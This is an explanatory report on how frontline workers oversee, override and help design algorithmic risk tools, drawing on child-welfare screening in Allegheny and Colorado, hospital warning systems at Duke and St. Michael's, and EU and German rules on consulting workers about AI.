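Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score at its child protection hotline in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate certain reports, including those that allege abuse as the law defines it. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family for investigation. An investigation can lead to a court removing a child from home.

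The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates its score from county records, including past child protection reports, criminal history and mental health care. The first version had two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw a single number from 1 to 20, the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" screen-in, which a supervisor could still override. Caseworkers made their own recommendation before running the tool, much as in cognitive forcing, and the final decision then went to a supervisor who could see the score.

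For about the first year and a half, database queries returned zeros for information that the county did have, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study what people do when a real tool fails, because showing staff false scores on purpose would have been unethical. The study compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the models should have produced.

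When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then accepted more than half of the under-scored families for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff had evidently identified many of the families whose risk the faulty scores understated.

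Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in over-scored families about as often as correctly scored families with the same displayed score. They screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory flag and 57% of those that should not have had it. Some over-scored families may have needed an investigation anyway, but staff seem to have avoided omission errors better than commission errors.

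Staff could have got these results without suspecting a fault, because the correct records were still in the county's database and a screener who read them would have reached the same decision whatever the score was. Staff were not simply ignoring the tool. The screen-in rate for reports that deserved the mandatory flag rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, although the need for a supervisor's approval probably explains some of the rise. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged staff mainly against the models' own corrected scores, so the comparison does not show that staff had information a working tool would have lacked. It does show the value of letting people see the original records as well as a summary.

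De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that having learned the job before the tool existed also helped staff. Their successors may not have that advantage, and Bainbridge long ago raised the same worry about later generations of operators. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without it. Following a sound score may improve novices' decisions, but it would leave fewer people likely to notice when a score is faulty.

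### Racial disparities with and without discretion

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions staff made with those the Allegheny tool would have made alone, by screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points in the staff's decisions and would have been 20 points under the tool alone. The county later sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the revised figures and covers only reports on which staff had a choice.

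| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The cut-off of 15 makes the tool look somewhat worse than it needs to. On the revised figures, using it would have led the county to investigate about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. But even under a much stricter rule, with the county investigating only the mandatory cases, the tool's gap is still wider than the staff's.

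The revision also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and staff using it. The tool alone was more accurate in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the new one (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better. They had measured accuracy by whether children were later reported again or placed in foster care, and the decision to investigate can affect both.

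The county says it never lets the tool decide alone, so a comparison with the staff's earlier decisions is more relevant to its policy. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) made that comparison in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. The three researchers, two of whom had helped to build the tool, found that it narrowed the gap between reports involving Black and white children by 3.3 points, from 10.9. For the highest-risk reports, where the default is to investigate, it narrowed the gap by 6 points. Screeners also differed less from one another after the tool was introduced. Staff using the tool therefore produced less disparity than the tool would have alone or than staff had without it.

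Staff could have narrowed the gap by leaving children in danger, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found some evidence against that. The share of reports that staff screened out but in which a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the county could have contributed. The overall gap also widened again in later years, although the reduction for high-risk reports lasted.

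### What staff said about the score

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. The workers' main complaint was that the score did not properly reflect the current allegation. One caseworker was handling a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended against investigating, but the caseworker decided to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. Another family scored 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. A third caseworker described families who scored high when an anonymous caller repeated an allegation that the county had just investigated and found baseless.

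Staff also believed that the tool scored poor families too high, because people who use public services leave more records than people with private therapists. That belief is harder to verify than a fact about one family. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. Cheng and colleagues point out that staff could still be right if other public records, such as those on mental health care, raised the same families' scores.

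Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base screening decisions on a family's race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they took a family's race into account to correct for prejudice among the people who report families. Knowing that a particular caller has exaggerated before helps a caseworker judge that caller's report, but discounting a report because callers in general are prejudiced may leave a child in danger, even if it is right on average.

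The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the table, when the county was using a newer version of the tool, so they offer possible explanations for the smaller gap but cannot confirm them. The newer version no longer used public assistance records and added a default against investigating some low-scoring families, though staff can override that default. The county still uses the tool to support call screeners and their supervisors, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services webpage *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

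### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence that workers can combine a score with what they know. It reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers read each allegation aloud. For randomly chosen families, they could then see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted foster care from past records. The workers knew that the score did not use the current allegation.

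Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have alone. The estimate relies on statistical modelling because the tool could not, for legal and practical reasons, decide any real cases. The result for their combined measure of harm to children was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046).

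*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a less flattering picture of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The researchers analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, and the team could see a score in some of those meetings. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to discount any that differed from their own view. The researchers found only two instances where a high score changed a decision. Workers explained disagreements by saying that the tool relied too much on the past and lacked context. That is a fair criticism of these tools, but people can use it to dismiss any score they dislike.

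### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Some of what workers know concerns their workplace more than the case in front of them. In 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, which estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores and called emergency doctors about high-risk patients. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the nurses' work in *Repairing Innovation* (2020).

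The nurses looked through a patient's chart before calling, learned when a busy doctor was likely to listen, and found tactful ways to bring a warning to someone who outranked them. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the tool had disrupted the hospital's routines and the nurses had to make it fit. The study relied on interviews and observation, so we can't know from it how many patients benefited. But staff elsewhere left sepsis alerts unacknowledged, and the contrast suggests that a hospital should plan and pay for this work.

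### When discretion brings in prejudice

People may also use their discretion to accept advice that suits their prejudices, though the evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. Their paper *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice when it matched stereotypes about a group, and this was equally true of advice from a human expert and from an algorithm. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to bias after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

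Alex Albright's study of Kentucky court records raises the same concern. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation when they make bail decisions. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, racial disparities grew after the tool was introduced because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 white defendants without bail, and judges override it for 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white defendants. The share released without bail then differs by 10 percentage points, even though the recommendations were identical.

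The difference in override rates does not rule out that the judges knew things about some defendants that the score did not reflect, but it does mean the judges should explain what those things were. Allegheny's staff and Kentucky's judges could both override a score, yet the disparity was smaller than the tool's own in Allegheny and larger in Kentucky, so the freedom to override is not a safeguard in itself.

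### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

The override for the child in custody is easy to defend. The caseworker relied on a specific fact that anyone could check, that made an investigation pointless, and that the score evidently did not reflect. The same fact would justify the same decision for any family. "The tool is too hard on poor families" is a much weaker reason, even if true, because a caseworker cannot tell from it how far this family's score is wrong. That reason could justify overriding a high score for almost any poor family, including one whose child is in danger.

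A supervisor reviewing an override can ask what the worker knew, whether the tool already had that information, and whether the worker would have done the same for a family of another race. The tool's confidence may do little to settle a disagreement. In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, choosing between the human and AI answers by the AI's stated confidence did little better than chance.

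A worker who gives a fact too much weight can make a bad override, even if the fact is true, relevant and new to the tool. If the nurse's sign were only twice as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, it would raise the risk from 10% to 18%, and a nurse who treated it as conclusive would be wrong about most patients who showed it. Workers can't learn the right weight without finding out what happened afterwards, which is one reason to keep records of overrides and their outcomes. Before the Allegheny tool arrived, the county's call screeners never learned what became of the families they had screened, whether or not anyone investigated.

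## Involving workers in choosing, designing and testing tools

Nurses who have a say before a hospital installs a tool may get a recurring fault fixed for every patient, or persuade the hospital not to install it, whereas overriding a bad recommendation helps one patient. Participatory design, in which developers and future users design a tool together and share the decisions, began as a way to give workers that influence.

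### Why participatory design began with unions

Researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia developed participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s, as employers began to computerise skilled work. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to the fear that computers would replace skilled workers or leave them with less skilled jobs. Making the software easier to use would not have removed that threat. If a typesetting program is easy enough to use, for example, a newspaper may no longer need trained typesetters.

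The founders therefore treated design as a matter of power as well as usability. Workers and employers might want different things from the same machine, and the founders believed workers had a democratic right to influence its design. They also thought designers had to learn how skilled people did the job, while workers had to learn what the technology could do. Strong unions gave these ideas some force. An employer that holds the workshops but still makes every decision itself has adopted only part of the method.

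Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review that found recent AI projects mostly inform or consult participants without sharing control. Another review found that participation usually starts after developers have made the main technical decisions.

### Deciding whether a problem needs a tool

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto involved its staff earlier. In 2017 it began developing CHARTwatch, software that warns staff when a patient on the general medicine ward is likely to die or need intensive care. About 4,000 patients enter the ward each year, and roughly 7% die or move to intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital brought the software into use.

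The project team first had to choose what to predict. It considered several options, including sepsis, kidney injury and hospital readmission. It then consulted the ward's doctors, hospital administrators and three patient and family advisers before settling on deterioration in general. The team also talked to nurses and read the records of ten randomly chosen patients who had deteriorated.

Staff can ask at this stage whether a prediction would solve the problem. Suppose they review 20 recent cases and find that in 15 of them a nurse had noticed the patient getting worse but couldn't get a doctor to come. A risk score would do little for those 15 patients, and the hospital might do better to hire another doctor or let nurses call the intensive care team directly.

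Frontline clinicians at Duke University Hospital proposed the Sepsis Watch tool in 2015. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical leaders there found a problem besides late detection: patients often received some of the recommended treatments but missed the follow-up steps due three and six hours later. The finished tool therefore tracks treatment as well as predicting sepsis.

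### Deciding what to buy

Both hospitals built their own software. Duke did so after finding no validated model available for adults in the emergency department. When a hospital buys a tool instead, its staff have fewer decisions to share in, and most of those come before it signs the contract. Staff can ask the supplier to run the tool on the hospital's own past records, let the hospital change the alert threshold, and allow a trial before the hospital commits. If managers consult staff only after the purchase, they may have a say only in minor matters such as the training schedule.

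Workers have even less influence over language models. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process could realistically shape the training of a model that costs more than a billion dollars. They see more scope for community influence in the software that other developers build on top of such models. Hospital staff could help decide which guidelines a chatbot searches, which tasks it may do and what it shows. But the supplier might later replace the underlying model, so staff would also want the contract to require a new trial each time.

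### Deciding which errors matter most

A warning system can catch more patients only by raising more false alarms, unless the model improves. The right balance depends on how much time staff have and what they can do for the patients the system flags. Developers cannot work this out from the data. At St. Michael's, clinicians said they would accept two false alarms for each correct one. They also wanted 24 to 48 hours' warning, because with less they would have too little time to act and with more they would not know what to do.

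If 280 of the ward's 4,000 patients deteriorate each year and the tool catches half of them, with two false alarms for each correct one, it correctly flags 140 patients and wrongly flags 280. Suppose a looser setting would catch 60% but raise four false alarms for each correct one. It would correctly flag 168 patients and wrongly flag 672. Catching the 28 extra patients would mean 392 more false alarms, or 14 for each extra patient caught. Nurses might still accept that if each alarm took two minutes to check, but probably not if it took twenty.

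Staff also need to agree on what counts as a correct alarm. The St. Michael's developers set the threshold using a broad definition of deterioration, which included death or a move to intensive care, palliative care or a small unit for sicker patients on the same ward. They also reported results counting only death or a move to intensive care.

| | Before launch (January to May 2020) | After launch (August 2020 to March 2022) |
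|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated, broad definition | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| False alarms for each correct one | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Flagged patients who died or went to intensive care | 17.2% | 25.7% |
| False alarms for each correct one | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Before launch, the tool came close to the clinicians' limit under the broad definition but was far outside it under the narrow one. A palliative care nurse might reasonably count an alert as a success if it led to a timely referral, while an intensive care nurse might call the same alert a false alarm.

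### Deciding what the screen shows

CHARTwatch sorts patients into high, medium and low risk. When a patient becomes high-risk, it sends a message to phones carried by the doctors and the nurse in charge, then sends no more about that patient for 48 hours. In March 2022, the team capped alerts at five per patient after feedback that a few patients were triggering a very large number of them. Patients who reach the cap still appear as high-risk on the doctors' lists.

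The software also emails every patient's risk group to the nurse in charge twice a day, in time for the next shift's nurse assignments. That nurse tries to assign high-risk patients to more experienced colleagues and to avoid giving several to one person. A developer who thought only about alerts could easily have missed this use.

At Duke, interface designers met repeatedly with the rapid response nurses who would use Sepsis Watch. The first version had a "snooze" function that hid a patient for 12 hours. The second version removed it and kept every patient visible, which should make omission errors less likely because nurses have no on-screen reminder of a hidden patient. After launch, the nurses began keeping notes on a standard paper form. The team took these notes as a sign of what the software lacked, and added longer comments and a marker for treatments that a doctor had ordered but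 nobody had yet given.

Staff can say whether a screen suits their work, but the experiments with explanations and agreeable chatbots showed that users' preferences are not a reliable guide to safety. A hospital also has to test what staff do when the screen shows something wrong.

### Judging a silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients but the staff treating them don't see its output. The trial at St. Michael's was due to last four months but ran for about nine because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Clinicians from the ward, intensive care and palliative care joined the developers and IT staff at weekly meetings to review it.

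The trial exposed faults that people in a workshop probably would not have predicted. The program had read "Na", the chemical symbol for sodium, as "NA", a code for missing data. The hospital had also switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so the developers had to rescale the results. Early versions of the model used nurses' notes and medication records. The developers removed both because the database connections were unreliable, and the model performed as well without them.

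Staff can help judge the tool by making their own predictions during the trial. St. Michael's collected more than 3,000 predictions from its doctors and nurses to compare with the model's. This comparison is useful because even an accurate tool adds little if it flags only patients nurses are already worried about.

Duke ran a three-month silent trial of its sepsis tool in which clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, 72 hours after the tool had flagged them. This kind of review can reveal false alarms but not the patients the tool missed. Reviewers could find those patients by checking the earlier scores of people who developed sepsis. Picking low-scored patients at random would be much slower. If 1% of them had sepsis, a sample of 50 would have a 61% chance of including no sepsis cases.

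Workers and silent trials can both miss rare failures. A nine-month trial on a ward with 4,000 patients a year covers about 3,000 patients, so if a fault affects one patient in 10,000, the trial has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Pou-Prom and colleagues suggest using failure mode and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Nurses are well placed to describe the consequences, such as what they would do at 3 a.m. if the risk list failed to update. The hospital prepared for such failures with messages telling staff when the system was down and when it was working again.

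### Agreeing on what would stop the launch

The developers at St. Michael's had chosen a threshold at which they expected 40% of alarms to be correct. The clinicians would accept at most two false alarms for each correct one, which meant at least 33% had to be correct. Before launch, the figure was 30.6%, and the hospital still launched the tool.

That may have been a sensible decision. CHARTwatch sends only two or three alerts a day for about 84 patients, and a small shortfall could be chance. If the 30.6% came from 150 flagged patients, for instance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 38%. But Pou-Prom and colleagues don't describe any result that would have stopped the launch, and neither do Sendak and colleagues. Without a threshold set in advance, managers who have spent two years on a project can decide after seeing the result that it is good enough.

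Staff and managers could instead write the rule before the trial starts. It would state the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, how many cases are needed to measure it, and who can call a halt. It should also cover how people respond to the tool, which a silent trial cannot measure because nobody acts on the output. Before launch, nurses could work through simulated patients, some with wrong scores. The hospital would delay the tool if the nurses missed too many of its errors or rejected too much of its good advice.

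St. Michael's limited the risk by starting with two of the ward's seven medical teams and adding the others over six weeks. A committee that included doctors and nurses met weekly to make changes. It is less clear who would have prevailed in a disagreement. At Duke, a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders approved all changes, and the rapid response nurses also approved the second version before it went live. In some countries, the law would give worker representatives a stronger position.

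### Who takes part, and on whose time

Hospitals often rely on "champions", respected colleagues who promote a new tool. In the weeks before Sepsis Watch went live, the doctors and nurses who had helped design it recommended it to others, while the statisticians and developers mostly kept away from frontline staff. Champions help win people over, but a hospital that invites only enthusiasts to its design meetings will hear less from nurses who find the alerts useless and from those who usually work nights. Staff could choose some of the participants, and the hospital could pick others at random from each shift.

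Duke's team also described Sepsis Watch as a "tool" and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications and presentations, as part of its effort to respect doctors' authority over patient care. However, this wording could make it harder for staff to take an informed part in choosing, designing and testing such tools. Nurses who don't know that the software learned from past records have less reason to ask which patients are missing from them.

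Participation takes time, and someone has to pay for it. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the work of the students and trainee doctors who helped. A nurse who has to attend meetings after a night shift, or leave colleagues short-handed to do so, will probably stop coming. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) quotes a workshop participant who said that monthly meetings with community members would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

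The least demanding form of participation is a single meeting. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes criticism of AI projects that hold one workshop or focus group to get reactions to what designers have already drafted. Participants at such a meeting can improve the wording of an alert but have little chance to question whether it should exist.

Many workplaces do not even consult workers about digital technology. In a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 European countries, 35% of those using digital technology said they consulted employees about its effects on health and safety, up from 24% in 2019. The figures come from *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* (2025), by the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The person who knew most about managing safety answered for each workplace, and employees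 might have given a lower figure. The question covered the effects of digital technology in general on staff, so the share of workplaces that consult workers about an AI tool's mistakes could be much smaller.

### When the tool decides or gives orders

Mushkani and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system should share decisions about it, from defining the problem to maintaining the system, with a right of veto throughout. Their plan draws on a literature review and four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. They didn't recruit frontline workers as a group or test the plan in a workplace.

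The questions workers need to settle also depend on how much the tool does by itself. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about AI systems they used regularly. The six doctors made the final decision themselves and wanted help checking the system's advice. The five bank employees had to explain loan decisions that software had made, so they needed reasons and alternatives to offer customers. The other five worked with systems that set schedules or made recommendations that everyone expected the workers to follow. They wanted ways to examine and challenge the system's pattern of decisions over time.

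Lee and colleagues warn that workers can remain accountable for a decision after the power to make it has passed to the software. Elish calls a worker in this position a moral crumple zone. Participants in a design meeting could prevent this by listing each action the software may take, who can stop it and who answers for it. If a hospital wanted an AI agent to order blood tests, for example, nurses and doctors might let it order routine ones but require approval for any that would delay treatment.

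The interviews are limited evidence about such agents. Each role came from a different kind of work, so some of the differences may come from the field, such as banking or medicine, more than from the software's authority. Many of the systems were conventional products, such as scheduling software, which the researchers counted as agents because of their effect on the work, regardless of how technically autonomous they were.

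### Does having a say help people catch errors?

The best-known experiments on giving people control over an algorithm measured whether they would use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts also forecast more accurately.

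They did better because they relied more on a good forecaster, which is different from finding its mistakes. A tight limit on adjustments would prevent them from correcting a serious mistake. A nurse who can move a risk score by only five points cannot correct a score that is 40 points too low. A little control could therefore make workers more comfortable with a tool without making anyone safer. It might also make them less careful if they start to think more highly of the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, cites earlier research which found that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve.

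Workers can also influence a tool by supplying its data. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out a trial of a warning system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping. A worried nurse may check a patient more often or write extra comments before the patient's measurements look alarming. NEJM Journal Watch reports a randomised trial of a similar system in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. In the units that had the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

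This is strong evidence that the warnings helped, but comparing units with and without the system cannot show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' input. The use of nurses' records also doesn't mean that they had a say, since developers can use those records without asking their opinion. If nurses began to rely on the system and checked patients less often, it would lose the signs of worry it depends on. And a nurse who takes a high score as confirmation of her own concern may be counting that concern twice.

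No published study appears to have measured whether helping to choose or design a tool reduces over-reliance on it. The closest evidence is indirect. Mushkani and colleagues cite case studies suggesting that frontline users can improve performance and uncover risks that developers miss. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that involving students in setting a tool's requirements also teaches them about AI while they are forming habits of reliance. People who know that a tool ignores nurses' notes may be quicker to doubt a low score, but they may also trust the tool more because they helped to build it.

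The hospital projects were not designed to settle this. Both teams valued staff involvement largely because it built trust and encouraged use. St. Michael's mainly measured staff response by whether staff took a flagged patient's vital signs as often as the agreed procedure required. They did so after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022, but this measure did not cover patients the tool failed to flag. Of the patients who deteriorated after launch, 44% had never reached the high-risk group, and nobody reported whether staff had watched them less closely than before.

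The patients' results also can't show whether involving workers helped. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) found that deaths on the ward, excluding patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% before CHARTwatch to 1.6% with it. Deaths also fell slightly in wards without the tool, and the difference between the two changes could have been due to chance. Even a clear benefit would have combined any effect of participation with the effects of the software, the new treatment procedure and the training.

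An experiment could isolate that effect. A hospital could randomly choose half of a group of willing nurses to help design a tool. The other half would get the same finished tool, and both halves would get the same amount of training. Some weeks later, both groups would assess simulated patients, some with right scores and some with wrong ones. The researchers would count how often each group followed wrong scores and how often it rejected right ones.

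## Consultation rights, works councils and union agreements

The hospitals in Toronto and North Carolina chose to involve their staff. When managers prefer to install a tool first and discuss it later, workers have only as much say as a law or contract gives them.

Nurses who want a different alert threshold on a hospital's new triage tool cannot insist on it if they have only rights to information and consultation. With a right to consent, they can keep the tool switched off until they and the hospital agree or an arbitrator rules.

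| Law | What the employer must do | If the workers' representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Tell workers before they become subject to a high-risk system | The employer may go ahead |
| EU Directive 2002/14 | Inform and consult about major changes to how work is organised | The employer may go ahead after consulting |
| German Works Constitution Act, section 90 | Inform and consult while still planning to use AI | The employer may go ahead after consulting |
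| German Works Constitution Act, section 87 | Reach agreement on devices that can monitor staff | The employer must wait for agreement or a binding ruling |
| US National Labor Relations Act | Bargain with a recognised union over working conditions | The employer may usually act once talks reach a genuine deadlock |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that triages emergency patients, many police tools, systems for hiring and managing workers, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. The Act exempts purely military systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

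Article 14 covers human oversight, and its duties fall mainly on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

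Awareness is a modest goal, since ChatGPT's errors misled even physicians with training in AI. A provider might claim that a warning in the manual, like the one for the Royal Majesty's autopilot, meets the requirement. A regulator could answer that Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including with suitable interface tools. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

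According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers such as hospitals and police forces must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. Support could include time to check, but the article sets no minimum time and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore train a pharmacist very well and still allow only two hours for checks that take five.

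Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The article applies to workers who "will be subject to the use of" the system. That clearly includes a nurse whose shifts are set by software, but it is less clear whether it includes a nurse who receives the software's advice about patients, because the system assesses the patients. The article sets no minimum notice period, so an employer could tell staff the day before.

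The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the second check disproportionate. Even with the exemption, police may not make a decision with harmful legal consequences for someone based solely on a match from recorded images. The earlier wrongful arrests suggest that police can easily meet this rule without independent evidence, since a line-up based on the same resemblance can look like separate evidence.

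### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as emergency triage and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

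The EU gave late technical standards as one of its reasons. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS).

Many tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a supplier first sells a triage tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private hospital that buys a copy in 2029 will have no duties to its nurses under Articles 14 and 26, because the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

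The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. It softens a training duty that already applies to all AI systems. Employers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Consultation rights elsewhere in EU law

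The AI Act leaves older consultation rights in place (*Recital 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The most general of these come from Directive 2002/14, which covers firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. Employers must consult worker representatives, with a view to reaching agreement, about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Introducing a tool that sets the order in which nurses see patients would probably require consultation, while introducing one that highlights an area on a scan might not.

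The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the rights to receive information about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions, and to challenge those decisions. Platforms must also consult worker representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, whom the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

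Under that directive, the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The same rule would be useful in a hospital. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have authority but does not protect them from dismissal or discipline for using it, so a nurse could be authorised to override a triage score and still have reason to fear being punished for it.

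Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that EU law leaves gaps for conventional employees. The Platform Work Directive does not cover them, the AI Act does not cover every program that manages staff, and data protection law does not prevent unreasonable targets. They also argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and they want collective bargaining to cover its introduction and design.

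The EU may soon fill some of these gaps. In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work (*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). The European Commission included the subject in its planned Quality Jobs Act and opened a second round of talks with unions and employers in July 2026 (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

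The Commission's proposal is due on December 15, 2026. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a leaked draft would have member states keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups. The text may change before the Commission adopts it, and Parliament and the member states would then have to approve it. Because the law concerns how staff are managed, it may do little about AI advice on patients. A sepsis tool, for example, would probably be covered only if the hospital also used it to direct or assess its nurses.

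### How German co-determination works

Germany gives some workers a right to consent. Suppose the nurses at a German hospital have elected a works council, and the company that runs the hospital wants a sepsis tool that records which nurse acknowledged each alert and how quickly.

Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, the hospital must inform the works council during the planning stage. The section has explicitly covered AI since 2021. The hospital must also discuss the effects on staff early enough to consider the council's suggestions and objections, but this section does not require the hospital to accept them.

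Section 80 entitles the council to the information and documents it needs. The council may also bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when one is necessary. Employers used to be able to dispute whether an expert was necessary, but since 2021 the law has treated one as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The two sides still have to agree on who the expert is and what the work will cost, so an employer can slow the process down.

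Section 87 gives the council the power to stop the tool. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has no intention of using it that way. The record of nurses' response times is enough to bring the tool under this rule. If the hospital switches the tool on without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to order the hospital to stop using it.

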